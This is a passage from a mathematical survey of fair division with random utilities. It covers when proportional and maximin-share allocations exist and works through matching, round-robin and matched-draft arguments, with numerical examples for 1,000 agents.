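3. Run threshold matching at this cutoff. Each link has probability at least $\beta$, far more than the $\ln n/n$ or so that a perfect matching requires, so with high probability every agent gets an item worth more than her share.

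Steps 2 and 3 involve the same utilities, but the union bound still covers both.

For $m = kn$, the proof splits the items into $k$ blocks of $n$ and matches each agent to one item in each block. Every agent gets $k$ items worth at least $(1+\delta)\mu$ each, which is enough because their proportional share is at most $k(1+\delta)\mu$.

The failure probability is exponentially small in the number of items. When links have a constant probability $\beta$, the probability that an agent has no links is $(1-\beta)^n$. Dickerson and colleagues' corresponding bound for envy-freeness shrinks only like $1/m$.

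Utilities can also follow a discrete distribution. Suppose each agent likes each item with probability 0.3, valuing the items she likes at 1 and the rest at 0. With $n$ agents and $n$ items, her proportional share is about 0.3, so one item she likes is enough. A matching that gives every agent such an item is also envy-free, because nobody values another agent's single item above 1. The argument about shared favourites does not apply, because an agent who likes 300 of 1,000 items has 300 tied favourites.

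If $m$ grows faster than $n$ without being a multiple of it, the proof again uses blocks of $n$ items and leaves out the remaining items, of which there are at most $n - 1$. Each agent loses less than one block's worth of utility as a result, which matters less as the number of blocks grows. With 1,000 agents, 3,500 items and uniform utilities, three blocks and a cutoff of 0.7 give everyone at least 2.1, while the average share is 1.75. The 500 leftover items can go to anybody. An agent's share depends on her utility for all the items, not on who holds them, so handing out extra items can't make a proportional allocation unproportional, although it can easily create envy.

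### A thousand agents and a thousand items

Suppose 1,000 agents share 1,000 items and utilities are uniform on $[0,1]$. An agent's total utility for the items has mean 500 and standard deviation 9.1, so her proportional share, which is that total divided by 1,000, has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.009. The largest of the 1,000 shares is typically about 0.53.

Threshold matching can give everyone far more than that. With a cutoff of 0.989, an agent accepts about 11 items on average, and by the Erdős–Rényi formula a perfect matching exists with probability of about 97 per cent. With a cutoff of 0.992, she accepts about eight, and the probability of a perfect matching is about one half. In a typical draw, then, everyone can get an item worth about 0.992 to her, nearly twice her share.

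Suksompong's proof uses very little of this room. At a cutoff of 0.6, each agent accepts about 400 items, and the probability that a particular agent accepts none is about $10^{-222}$.

The surplus is also enough when there are more items. With 1,800 items, shares average 0.9 and rarely reach 0.95. Matching the agents to the first 1,000 items with a cutoff of 0.989 gives everyone her share, so the other 800 items can go to anyone.

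### Round-robin from $2n$ items

Suksompong's theorems leave out cases such as $m = 1.5n$ or $m = 2n + 1$, where $m$ is neither a multiple of $n$ nor of larger order than $n$. For PDF-bounded distributions with mean $\mu$ at most 1/2, Manurangsi and Suksompong cover these cases with a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a proportional allocation with high probability for every $m \ge n$. The algorithm uses round-robin when $m \ge 2n$ and a two-stage matching when $m$ is between $n$ and $2n$. The condition on $\mu$ is necessary because, when $\mu > 1/2$ and $m = 2n - 1$, some agent gets at most one item, and the agents' proportional shares exceed the value of any single item.

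The tightest case for round-robin is $m = 2n$ with uniform utilities. Every agent's proportional share is then about 1, with deviations of order $1/\sqrt n$. Each agent chooses her first item from more than $n$ items, so its value to her is almost exactly 1. Her second item only has to make up the difference between that value and her share, and almost any item is enough. Only agents who pick near the end of the second round risk falling short of their share.

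The last agent takes the one remaining item. Its value to her is roughly uniformly distributed, so it fails to cover the gap with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. The agent just before her chooses from two items and fails only if she values both too little, which has probability of order $1/n$. With three items to choose from, the probability is of order $n^{-3/2}$, and it keeps falling for earlier agents. The union bound adds these probabilities over all $n$ agents, and the last agent accounts for nearly the whole sum.

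For 1,000 agents and 2,000 items, a direct estimate gives:

| Agent | Items left at her second pick | Chance that she gets less than her share |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.6 per cent |
| Second to last | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Third to last | 3 | 2 in a million |

One extra item makes round-robin much less likely to fail. With 2,001 items, the last agent chooses between two at her second pick, and the chance that any agent gets less than her proportional share drops to about 1 in 10,000.

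Round-robin exceeds the proportional share by a wider margin when $m$ is further above $2n$. With $2.5n$ items, shares rise to 1.25, but even the last agent makes her second pick from about $n/2$ items, so her first two items are each worth almost 1. With $3n$ items, shares are 1.5 and an agent's first two picks are worth almost 2. Once $m$ is of order $n \log n/\log\log n$, round-robin is envy-free with high probability and therefore proportional.

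The upper bound on the density matters because it limits the chance that the last item is nearly worthless. Suppose instead that each agent values each item at 1 or 0 with equal probability. With $2n$ items, the last agent's share is above 1 in about half of all draws, and she then needs two items that she likes. She likes the last remaining item only half the time, so round-robin gives her less than her share in about a quarter of all draws. Suksompong's matching still gives every agent her share, because each agent gets two items that she likes.

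Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues had already proved the round-robin result for uniform utilities in *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations* (2018). Their bounds are useful for realistic numbers of agents, unlike the constants in the round-robin theorem for envy-freeness. With $2.4n$ items and at least 41 agents, the failure probability is below $1.7/n$, or under 2 per cent for 100 agents. If $n$ is fixed and $m$ grows, the failure probability is $O(1/m)$.

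For exactly $2n$ items, Amanatidis and colleagues state a failure probability of $O(\log n/n)$, which is too low. In their integral, the last agent's chance of falling short is proportional to the square of the gap she has to cover, but for a uniformly distributed item it should be proportional to the gap itself. The corrected probability is about $0.16/\sqrt n$, in line with the estimate of Manurangsi and Suksompong. It tends to zero, so the theorem still holds.

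### Why round-robin fails just below $2n$ items

With $2n - 1$ items, round-robin gives the last agent a single item, worth at most 1 to her. Under uniform utilities, her proportional share is above 1 in about half of draws. So with 1,000 agents, reducing the number of items from 2,000 to 1,999 raises the failure probability from 0.6 per cent to about one half. With 1,990 items, ten agents get one item each, and each has about a 40 per cent chance of falling short of her share. All ten get their shares in less than 1 per cent of draws.

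Round-robin also does badly at the other end of the range, with exactly $n$ items. The last agent takes the leftover item, which is worth less than her share half the time. The agent before her falls short a quarter of the time, the one before that an eighth, and so on, so everyone gets her share in only about 29 per cent of draws. Round-robin works in the middle of the range, for example at $1.5n$ items, because the last agent still chooses from about $n/2$ items and one good item is enough to meet her share of 0.75.

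Near $2n$ items, an agent's place in the order determines whether she gets a second item. Many agents could get their proportional share from one item, but the last agent in the order may not be one of them.

### Two-stage matching

Manurangsi and Suksompong instead give second items to the agents who need them. Their algorithm for $n \le m \le 2n$ works as follows.

1. Run threshold matching on the first $n$ items. The cutoff is $1 - 1.1\log n/(\alpha n)$, where $\alpha$ is the lower bound on the density, so everyone gets an item worth almost 1.
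2. List the agents whose item is worth less than their share. Link each of them to every remaining item that would make up the difference.
3. Find a matching that gives each listed agent one of these items, and hand out the rest arbitrarily.

With fewer than about $1.9n$ items, the shares stay clearly under 1 and the list is empty. The second stage matters only when $m$ is close to $2n$.

When $m = 2n - 1$ and the mean is 1/2, the shares vary around 1 by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, while the cutoff is only about $\log n/n$ below 1. For large $n$, about half the agents therefore need a second item, and $n - 1$ items remain for them. These agents fall so little short of their shares that nearly any remaining item would make up the difference.

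With 1,000 agents the proportion is closer to two thirds. The items from the first stage fall short of 1 by about 0.005 on average, which matters because the shares' standard deviation is only 0.013. So about 660 agents compete for 999 items. The largest gap is about 0.05, so each of these agents would accept about 95 per cent or more of the items.

An agent's share includes her utilities for the remaining items, so the list of agents who need a second item is not independent of the links in the second stage. Manurangsi and Suksompong get around this by showing that the matching exists whichever agents are on the list. They first show that, with high probability, the list has at most $0.6n$ agents. They then check Hall's condition for every group of up to $0.6n$ agents at once.

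A group of $k$ agents fails the condition only if all $k$ reject the same $0.3n$ or more items. If each agent accepts each item with probability at least 1/2, a given group rejects a given set of that size with probability at most $2^{-0.3kn}$. There are at most $n^{2k}$ ways to choose the group and the set, so the sum of these probabilities still tends to zero.

### The welfare-maximizing allocation

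Both algorithms give every agent something before any agent gets much. The welfare-maximizing allocation has no such safeguard. Manurangsi and Suksompong used a coupon-collector argument to prove that when $m$ is of smaller order than $n \log n$, this allocation almost surely leaves some agent with nothing, so it is not even proportional.

Winning at least one item is not enough for proportionality either. With 1,000 agents and 20,000 items, $m$ is nearly three times $n \ln n$, and almost every agent wins an item. But an agent's proportional share is about 10 and each item is worth at most 1 to her, so she needs about ten items. Agents win 20 items on average, but about five of the 1,000 win nine or fewer. The allocation is therefore almost never proportional, although proportional allocations exist from 1,000 items onwards.

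### Proportionality from disagreement

Gagushin, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2025), in *On the Existence of Fair Allocations for Goods and Chores*, obtain proportional allocations without using matchings. They start from a division that lets agents own fractions of items, and measure how far each agent's tastes are from the average of all agents' tastes.

Scale each agent's utilities so that they add up to 1, and call the result $w_i(g)$. Let $\bar w(g)$ be the average of $w_i(g)$ over all agents. Now give each agent a fraction of each item in proportion to her scaled utility for it, which is $w_i(g)/(n\,\bar w(g))$. Her utility is

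$$\sum_g w_i(g)\cdot\frac{w_i(g)}{n\,\bar w(g)} = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sum_g \frac{(w_i(g) - \bar w(g))^2}{\bar w(g)}\right).$$

The sum on the right is the $\chi^2$-divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. It is zero if her tastes match the average exactly and positive otherwise. So each agent gets at least her proportional share, and more the further her tastes are from the average.

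For uniform utilities and large $n$ and $m$, the sum is close to 1/3, so each agent gets about a third more than her share. Each agent loses less than one item when standard rounding methods turn the fractions into whole items. An item is worth at most about $2/m$ on the new scale, and the surplus is about $1/(3n)$, so the surplus covers the loss once $m$ is above about $6n$. This is weaker than the bound of $n$ items, which Gagushin and colleagues acknowledge by saying their result matches the earlier one up to a constant factor. However, the formula does not depend on a random model, so it applies to any particular set of utilities.

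### How high the lowest utility can go

When $m = n$, proportionality requires only that each agent get an item somewhat better than average. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, worked out how much more is possible by studying the max-min value, the largest utility that an allocation can guarantee to its worst-off agent. Unlike proportionality, this value requires comparing utilities between agents, which makes sense here because the utilities all come from one distribution.

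If $F(x)$ is the probability that an item is worth at most $x$, the max-min value at $m = n$ is close to

$$F^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{\ln n}{n}\right)$$

for large $n$. An agent has on average $\ln n$ items worth more than this. The theorem covers continuous distributions with a finite maximum and many without one, including the exponential, lognormal and Pareto distributions.

With $n$ items, an allocation that leaves nobody empty-handed gives everyone exactly one. So everyone can have at least $\tau$ exactly when the graph linking each agent to the items they value at $\tau$ or more has a perfect matching. By the Erdős–Rényi theorem, a perfect matching goes from unlikely to likely at a link probability of about $\ln n/n$, and $F^{-1}$ turns this probability into a cutoff. For 1,000 agents and uniform utilities, the formula gives 0.993, close to the typical value of 0.992 above. In simulations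 with 1,000 draws for each size, Glazner and Leshem find that the max-min value approaches the formula as $n$ grows.

For bounded utilities on the usual scale, the formula tends to 1, while the shares tend to $\mu$. So at $m = n$ every agent can get about $1/\mu$ times her share, or twice her share for uniform utilities. This also loses almost no total utility. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 items, the welfare-maximizing allocation has a total of about 999 but leaves about 368 agents with nothing. A matching with a cutoff of 0.989 gives every agent an item and has a total of at least 989.

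Glazner and Leshem also show that with $Ln$ items, for a fixed whole number $L$, the max-min value is about $L$ times as large. Between multiples of $n$ it hardly grows, because somebody always has at most $\lfloor m/n \rfloor$ items. The shares, in contrast, grow steadily with $m$. For uniform utilities and large $n$, the approximate values are:

| Items | Max-min value | Average share |
|---|---|---|
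| $n$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $1.5n$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $2n - 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2n$ | 2 | 1 |
| $3n - 1$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| $3n$ | 3 | 1.5 |

The slack disappears only just below $2n$ items. No allocation there can guarantee every agent a value above 1, and about half the agents have proportional shares above 1. A proportional allocation still exists because the agents who get only one item can be chosen from those whose shares are at most 1.

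Utilities with no upper bound don't have this problem. If they are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the formula gives $\ln n - \ln\ln n$, which grows without limit, while the shares stay near 1 at $m = n$. With 1,000 agents the formula gives 5.0, and the typical max-min value is about 4.8. The shares are only about 2 at 1,999 items, so one well-matched item per agent is enough, and the same matching still covers everyone's share at 4,000 items. For a Pareto distribution with a heavier tail, where the chance of a utility above $x$ is $(1+x)^{-3}$, the formula gives 4.2 for 1,000 agents, and the mean is only 0.5.

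## Why does proportionality depend on the average value of an item?

Manurangsi and Suksompong's theorem for every $m \ge n$ assumes that the mean $\mu$ is at most 1/2. Short summaries often omit this condition. Manurangsi and Suksompong leave it out of their own abstract and out of their paper on chores, where they recall the result. Gagushin and colleagues write that the result holds whenever constants bound the density from above and below. This is false because, if $\mu$ is above 1/2, proportional allocations almost never exist for some numbers of items well above $n$.

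### Two counterexamples with $2n - 1$ items

With $2n - 1$ items, at least one agent gets at most one item, because giving every agent two would take $2n$ items. Both published counterexamples use utilities for which one item is too little for any agent.

Suksompong draws utilities uniformly from $[0.4, 0.6]$ for $2n - 1$ items. Each agent therefore values all the items together at $0.8n - 0.4$ or more, and one $n$-th of that is above 0.6 once there are three or more agents. No single item is worth more than 0.6, so every agent needs at least two. There are fewer than $2n$ items, so no proportional allocation exists, whatever utilities are drawn. The same argument works for any number of items $m$ strictly between $1.5n$ and $2n$, because $0.4m/n$ is then above 0.6.

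Manurangsi and Suksompong let $D$ be any distribution on $[0,1]$ with mean $1/2 + \varepsilon$. An agent values all the items together at about $n(1 + 2\varepsilon)$ on average, even though some may be nearly worthless to her. By the Chernoff and union bounds, all $n$ agents almost surely have totals above $n$. Every agent's share is then above 1, the most that one item can be worth.

This second argument needs more agents as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Take the density $0.94 + 0.12x$, which has mean 0.51. With 1,000 agents and 1,999 items, the average share is 1.02 and the standard deviation is 0.013, so about 65 agents have shares below 1. Only one agent has to receive a single item, and she can be one of those 65, so a proportional allocation almost certainly exists. With 10,000 agents and 19,999 items, the standard deviation is 0.004, and the chance that any agent has a share below 1 is about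 half a per cent.

The condition on the mean concerns the value of an average item relative to the best possible item, so it applies only after utilities are scaled to have a maximum of 1. Utilities on $[0.4, 0.6]$ with mean 1/2 fail the condition because their scaled mean is $5/6$, even though their unscaled mean would satisfy it. The theorem requires a PDF-bounded distribution, whose density is positive all the way up to 1, so its utilities need no scaling.

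### Gaps between the multiples of $n$

The same reasoning works for more than $2n$ items. Let $k$ be the whole part of $c = m/n$. Giving every agent $k+1$ items would take more than $m$ items, so some agent gets at most $k$, and they are worth at most $k$ to her. Her share is close to $c\mu$, and with high probability this is true of all agents at once. A proportional allocation therefore almost surely does not exist if $c\mu$ is above $k$ by a fixed margin. Since $c$ is below $k + 1$, this rules out the range

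$$\frac{k}{\mu} < c < k+1.$$

When $k = 0$, the range covers every case with fewer items than agents, so some agent gets nothing. Both counterexamples above fall in the range for $k = 1$.

The width of the gap is $1 - k(1-\mu)/\mu$, which is positive only if $k < \mu/(1-\mu)$. When $\mu$ is at most 1/2, $\mu/(1-\mu)$ is at most 1, so there is no gap for any $k \geq 1$. The theorem's condition comes from this. When $\mu$ is larger, the gaps get narrower as $k$ grows, and the last one ends below $n/(1-\mu)$ items.

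Outside the gaps, threshold matching gives a proportional allocation. Suppose $k \ge 1$ and $c\mu$ is below $k$ by a fixed margin. Suksompong's proof for multiples of $n$ still works for the first $kn$ items if we raise the cutoff from just above the mean to $1 - \varepsilon$. The higher cutoff makes up for what the other $m - kn$ items add to the shares. Since 1 is the highest possible value, each agent values each item above this cutoff with fixed positive probability, so the matchings almost surely exist and give every agent $k$ items worth at least $k(1-\varepsilon)$ in total. Every share is almost surely close to $c\mu$, so this is enough for everyone if the constant $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and the remaining items can go to anybody. The argument depends only on the mean and maximum of $D$, so it also works for utilities that are always 0 or 1. It covers any fixed $c$, and Suksompong's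 other theorem covers the case where $m$ grows faster than $n$.

Near the lower end of a gap, at about $kn/\mu$ items, some shares are above $k$ and others below. Agents with shares above $k$ need $k+1$ items, so whether a proportional allocation exists depends on whether there are enough spare items for them. The shares vary by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and a new item adds about $\mu/n$ to each share, so the transition from existence to non-existence spans on the order of $\sqrt n$ items.

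No published paper on random instances appears to state this rule, but its parts have been published. Manurangsi and Suksompong's counterexample covers the non-existence half for $k = 1$. For the existence half, *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division* (Manurangsi, Suksompong and Yokoyama, 2025) proves a lemma that gives each agent a prescribed number of items with values near the top of the range, and this number can be $k$ for every agent. The paper focuses on agents with unequal entitlements, but its existence theorem also covers equal ones. The theorem gives a proportional allocation whenever the number of items exceeds $n/(1-\mu)$ by at least a fixed percentage, a range in which the rule also has no gaps.

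Suksompong noted that whether $n$ divides $m$ matters when $m/n$ stays bounded and stops mattering when $m/n$ grows without limit. By the gap rule, divisibility already stops mattering at $1/(1-\mu)$ items per agent.

### One gap: the density $1/2 + x$

The density $1/2 + x$ on $[0,1]$ lies between 1/2 and 3/2, so it is PDF-bounded. Its mean is

$$\int_0^1 x\left(\tfrac12 + x\right)dx = \tfrac14 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac{7}{12}.$$

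Here $\mu/(1-\mu) = 1.4$, so the only gap is at $k = 1$, from $12/7 \approx 1.714$ to 2 items per agent. This contradicts the version of the theorem stated in Gagushin and colleagues' paper, but not their own result, which is for uniform utilities with mean 1/2. The mirror-image density $3/2 - x$ has the same bounds, but its mean is $5/12$ and it has no gaps.

An agent whose share is above 1 needs at least two items, and everyone else needs at least one. For 1,000 agents, a normal approximation to the shares gives:

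| Items | Average share | Agents with a share above 1 | Items left after one each | Does a proportional allocation exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 0.992 | about 230 | 700 | almost certainly |
| 1,750 | 1.021 | about 960 | 750 | almost certainly not |
| 1,800 | 1.050 | almost always all | 800 | almost certainly not |
| 1,999 | 1.166 | all | 999 | almost certainly not |
| 2,000 | 1.167 | all | 1,000 | almost certainly |

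Proportionality fails most decisively well inside the gap. At 1,999 items, one agent with a share of at most 1 could be enough to make a proportional allocation possible. At 1,800 items, at least 200 agents would need such a share, and each agent has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having one.

### Four gaps: uniform utilities on $[0.4, 0.6]$

Suksompong's example becomes uniform on $[2/3, 1]$ after scaling, with $\mu = 5/6$ and $\mu/(1-\mu) = 5$. The gaps are therefore at $k = 1, 2, 3$ and 4:

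| Items each agent can count on | Gap, in items per agent | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 to 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 to 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.8 to 5 | 0.2 |

The gaps together cover half of the range from $n$ to $5n$. Suksompong's argument, which uses the lowest possible value of an item, applies only to the part of the first gap above $1.5n$. In the rest of that gap and in the other three, the result depends on the shares being close to their average, so proportional allocations are very unlikely but not impossible.

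With 1,000 agents, the first gap begins between 1,190 and 1,200 items. At 1,190, at most about 80 agents need a second item, and 190 items are left over. Any of these is enough, because every item is worth at least $2/3$. At 1,200, about 500 agents need a second item, but only 200 items are left over.

For $k = 5$, the formula gives an empty range, from 6 to 6. Just below $6n$ items, the situation is the same as for ordinary uniform utilities just below $2n$. With $6n - 1$ items, about half the agents have shares above 5 and need a sixth item, and $n - 1$ items are available for them, so a proportional allocation exists with high probability.

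### Adding items can destroy proportionality

With the density $1/2 + x$ and 1,000 agents, a proportional allocation almost certainly exists for 1,700 items, almost certainly does not for 1,800, and almost certainly does again for 2,000. A new item raises every agent's share by $\mu/n$ on average, but only one agent can have it. Shares rise steadily with the number of items, but the number of items that every agent can have goes up only at multiples of $n$.

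Suppose the 1,000 agents divide 1,700 items proportionally and then find another 100. They can hand these out without making anyone worse off. Yet the new allocation is almost certainly not proportional, because the extra items also count towards the shares. If the agents threw them away, the original allocation would be proportional again.

For $\mu$ above 1/2, the existence threshold is therefore not a single number. Proportional allocations exist from $n$ items up to the first gap, and then between the gaps. The last gap ends at

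$$n\left\lceil \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \right\rceil$$

items, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is $2n$ and $5n$ in the two cases above, $9n$ for $\mu = 0.9$, and $99n$ for $\mu = 0.99$. As $\mu$ approaches 1, all items become worth nearly the same, and the gaps fill almost all the space between one multiple of $n$ and the next. MMS allocations still exist with high probability inside the gaps.

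### Other guarantees for large means

Two other methods also guarantee proportional allocations when $\mu$ is above 1/2, but they need many more items. Gagushin and colleagues' criterion is based on how far each agent's tastes are from the average. For large random instances it simplifies to $c \ge \mu/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $D$. The variance of a distribution on $[0,1]$ is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the criterion never applies with fewer than $1/(1-\mu)$ items per agent. The criterion is therefore consistent with the gaps, but the remark about bounded densities is not.

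Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025), in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, keep the condition on the mean in their version of the theorem for $n$ to $2n$ items and repeat the pigeonhole counterexample. For larger means, they prove that $rn$ items are enough if no item has a mean above some $b < 1$, where $r = \lceil 2(3+b)/(1-b) \rceil$.

| Distribution | Last gap ends at | Manurangsi and colleagues | Gagushin and colleagues | Kale and colleagues |
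|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density $1/2 + x$ | $2n$ | $2.4n$ | $7.6n$ | $18n$ |
| Uniform on $[2/3, 1]$ | $5n$ | $6n$ | $90n$ | $46n$ |

(The second distribution is not PDF-bounded on $[0,1]$, but the matching proofs use only its density near 1.)

The proof by Kale and colleagues contains a mistake. To bound an agent's total, they argue that she almost surely values at most half of the items at more than $(1+b)/2$. But if the distributions put three quarters of their probability close to 1, she almost surely values more than half of the items that highly. The theorem is still true, and the Chernoff bound gives a better version of it. Each agent's proportional share is at most about $cb$, while matching gives every agent $\lfloor c \rfloor$ items worth almost 1, so any $c$ above $1/(1-b)$ by a fixed margin is enough.

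### Utilities with no upper limit

The gap argument relies on $k$ items being worth at most $k$. If $D$ has no maximum, one well-chosen item can be worth more than any fixed share. With exponential utilities, for example, there are no gaps, because the value that an allocation can guarantee to everyone grows like $\ln n$ while the shares stay close to $c$.

Scaling leads to the same conclusion. Suksompong divides all utilities by their maximum, which is a constant when $D$ is bounded. For exponential utilities, the maximum depends on the draw and grows with the number of agents and items. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 items, the largest utility is about 14, so the scaled mean is about 0.07. The scaled mean tends to zero as $n$ grows, but gaps require it to be above 1/2.

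An upper limit alone does not create gaps. An exponential distribution cut off at any maximum value still makes low values more likely than high ones, so its mean is less than half the maximum.

The effect of item values having no upper limit may appear only with a very large number of agents. Suppose each item is worth 10 plus an exponential amount with mean 1. With 1,000 agents and 1,900 items, proportional shares are about 20.9, so an agent with one item needs its exponential part to be at least 10.9. Only about 35 agents value any item that highly, but at least 100 get at most one item, so a proportional allocation almost certainly does not exist. By Glazner and Leshem's formula, one item each is enough for every number of items up to $2n$ only once there are about 2.4 million agents.

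## When does a maximin-share allocation exist?

With fewer items than agents, every maximin share is 0 and every allocation is an MMS allocation. With $m = n$, an agent's best partition puts each item in its own bundle, so her maximin share is the value of her least favourite item, and any allocation that gives each agent one item is an MMS allocation. With $n + 1$ items, her best partition puts her two least favourite items together and each other item in its own bundle. Letting the first $n - 1$ agents pick their favourite remaining item in turn and giving the last agent the remaining two therefore produces an MMS allocation.

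None of this depends on the utilities being random. Kurokawa and colleagues extend the guarantee to $n + 4$ items, and Feige and colleagues to $n + 5$, according to *On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees* (2023), although with more items some rare instances have no MMS allocation. Unlike envy-freeness and proportionality, the maximin share therefore does not require a minimum number of items. With random utilities, MMS allocations do not become unlikely at larger numbers of items either.

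### A theorem for any number of items

Kurokawa and colleagues require only that each agent's distribution have variance at least $c_0 > 0$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number $K$, depending only on $c_0$ and $\varepsilon$, such that an MMS allocation exists with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ whenever $n$ or $m$ is at least $K$. The theorem places no condition on the means, the densities, or how $m$ relates to $n$. For example, Ana's utilities can be uniform while Bea values every item at either 0 or 1.

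In the symmetric model with a fixed $D$, the variance condition can be dropped. If the variance is zero, all items have the same value, and any allocation that divides the items as evenly as possible is an MMS allocation.

Part of the theorem also follows from results on proportionality, because every proportional allocation is an MMS allocation. The later theorem of Manurangsi and Suksompong therefore covers every $m \ge n$ for PDF-bounded distributions with mean at most 1/2. It does not cover larger means, discrete utilities or agents with different distributions.

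The proof uses one argument when $m \ge \alpha n \ln n$, where $\alpha$ depends on $c_0$, and another when $m < n^{8/7}$. For large $n$ these ranges overlap, so they cover every number of items.

### Many items: an envy-free allocation is enough

An envy-free allocation is always an MMS allocation, so for $m \ge \alpha n \ln n$ Kurokawa and colleagues adapt Dickerson and colleagues' argument. They adapt it because giving each item to the agent who values it most can leave others with nothing when the distributions differ.

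Under the adapted rule, an agent qualifies for an item if its value to her lies in the top $1/n$ of her own distribution. With ten agents and utilities uniform on $[0,1]$, that means a value of at least 0.9. The rule gives the item to a random qualifying agent, or to a random agent if nobody qualifies. For distributions with ties, such as 0-or-1 utilities, the rule randomly counts just enough of the tied values as qualifying that each agent qualifies with probability $1/n$.

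Each agent now has the same chance, $1/n$, of getting each item, and she tends to get items she likes. With 1,000 agents, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one agent's utility for a given item is in the top 0.1 per cent of her distribution. So about 63 per cent of the items an agent gets are in her top 0.1 per cent, and the rest are ordinary. If her utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the items she gets are worth 0.82 to her on average, and the items she doesn't get are worth about 0.5.

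Kurokawa and colleagues prove that this difference is at least $c_0/16$ for any distribution with variance at least $c_0$. They use the variance only in this step. Chernoff and union bounds then rule out envy with high probability.

### Few items: the matched draft

With fewer items, an envy-free allocation often does not exist. Kurokawa and colleagues use a procedure they call the matched draft, which considers only how each agent ranks the items, not their values.

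Rankings can be enough to show that an agent has her maximin share, because that share is the value of the worst bundle in some split. Suppose Ana receives two items, and every possible split contains a bundle of at most two items that all rank below both of hers. Whatever the items' values are, she values her own bundle at least as much as the worst bundle of any split, so she has her maximin share.

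The draft works as follows.

1. Fix the sizes of the bundles. Every agent is to get either $\lfloor m/n \rfloor$ or $\lceil m/n \rceil$ items. The number of agents who get one item fewer than the others is $s = n\lceil m/n \rceil - m$.
2. Replace each agent by as many copies of her as she is to get items, which makes $m$ copies in total.
3. Let $\Delta = (\ln n)^3$. Link an agent's first copy to her top $\Delta$ items, her second copy to the next $\Delta$ items in her ranking, and so on.
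4. Look for a perfect matching between copies and items, and give each agent the items matched to her copies.

The draft fails if there is no perfect matching. If it succeeds, an agent with $k$ items has one of her top $\Delta$ items, one of the next $\Delta$, and so on down to rank $k\Delta$.

The Erdős–Rényi theorem does not apply directly, because the links are not independent. Each copy has exactly $\Delta$ links, and two copies of the same agent never link to the same item. Kurokawa and colleagues therefore check Hall's condition. A perfect matching is missing only if some group of $i$ copies has links to at most $i - 1$ items in total. If the links were independent, the chance that all the links from a given group would land in a given set of $i - 1$ items would be

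$$\left(\frac{i-1}{m}\right)^{i\Delta}.$$

The dependence only helps, since copies that cannot share items are less likely to fit in a small set. The sum of these probabilities over all groups and all sets tends to zero. A random graph needs about $\ln m$ links per copy to have a perfect matching, and the draft gives each copy $(\ln n)^3$.

### A thousand agents and 1,500 items

Suppose 1,000 agents share 1,500 items. In the draft, 500 agents get one item and 500 get two. Since $(\ln 1000)^3 \approx 330$, each agent's first copy can be matched to any of her top 330 items, and a second copy to any of the items ranked from 331 to 660. The chance that some item can't be matched to any copy is below $10^{-170}$.

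One item from an agent's top 330 is enough to give her her maximin share, because that share is at most the value of her 500th-best item. In any split of the items into 1,000 bundles, if a bundle is empty, the worst bundle is worth 0. If none is empty, at least 500 bundles contain a single item, because 501 bundles of two or more items and 499 single items would take at least 1,501 items. The worst of these single items is worth no more than her 500th-best item.

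Every agent in the draft gets an item from her top 330, so everyone gets more than her maximin share. With uniform utilities, the 500th-best item is worth about 0.67 and the 330th-best about 0.78.

At this size, plain round-robin is a simpler way to get an MMS allocation, and it almost certainly works. The last agent makes her first pick from 501 items, which are a random selection with respect to her preferences. The chance that none of them is among her top 500 is about $10^{-114}$. Every other agent chooses from more items, so she is even less likely to miss her top 500. An envy-free allocation almost certainly does not exist for these numbers.

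### Why the number of smaller bundles matters

The general proof counts bundles in the same way. Take an agent and call her top $\Delta\lceil m/n \rceil$ items good. Suppose she could find a split in which every bundle contains a good item or has at least $\lceil m/n \rceil$ items. The number of bundles would then be at most

$$n + \Delta\lfloor m/n \rfloor - \frac{s}{\lceil m/n \rceil}$$

when $n$ does not divide $m$. If $s$ is large enough, this is less than $n$, which is a contradiction. So every split contains a bundle of at most $\lfloor m/n \rfloor$ items, none of them good. The draft gives every agent at least that many good items, so she gets her maximin share.

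Kurokawa and colleagues use this count when $s$ is above $n^{1/3}$. The count requires $s$ to exceed $\Delta\lfloor m/n \rfloor\lceil m/n \rceil$. With fewer than $n^{8/7}$ items, that quantity grows roughly like $n^{2/7}$, slower than $n^{1/3}$.

For 1,000 agents and 1,500 items, the general count falls just short because it allows up to 1,080 bundles. It counts all of the top 660 items as good, although one item from the top 330 is enough. Counting only those 330 gives at most 915 bundles.

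When $s$ is small, the draft can fail to give everyone her maximin share. Suppose there are $2n - 1$ items, so that one agent gets a single item, and that all items have fairly similar values. She can split the items into her favourite on its own and $n - 1$ pairs, each worth more than the favourite. Her maximin share is therefore the value of her favourite item, and she falls short if she gets any other single item.

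For $s \le n^{1/3}$, Kurokawa and colleagues therefore let the $s$ agents with smaller bundles take their top $\lfloor m/n \rfloor$ items before the draft starts. These items are worth at least the agent's maximin share, because every split includes a bundle with at most $\lfloor m/n \rfloor$ items. With so few agents, their choices almost surely do not overlap. For example, with 1,000 agents and 1,995 items, five agents each take their favourite item, and the chance that two of them want the same one is about 0.5 per cent. The other 995 agents share the remaining 1,990 items in a matched draft.

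The remaining agents each get $\lceil m/n \rceil$ items, and a similar count shows that this is enough when $\Delta\lceil m/n \rceil^2$ is below $n$. With two items per agent, the inequality holds once there are about 1,600 agents.

Removing items before the draft also removes some of its links. Kurokawa and colleagues bound this loss with Markov's inequality, but their proof multiplies the bound by the number of copies, which makes it too weak. The gap is easy to close because the removed items are a random selection from the remaining agents' point of view, and the probability that any copy loses three or more links tends to zero.

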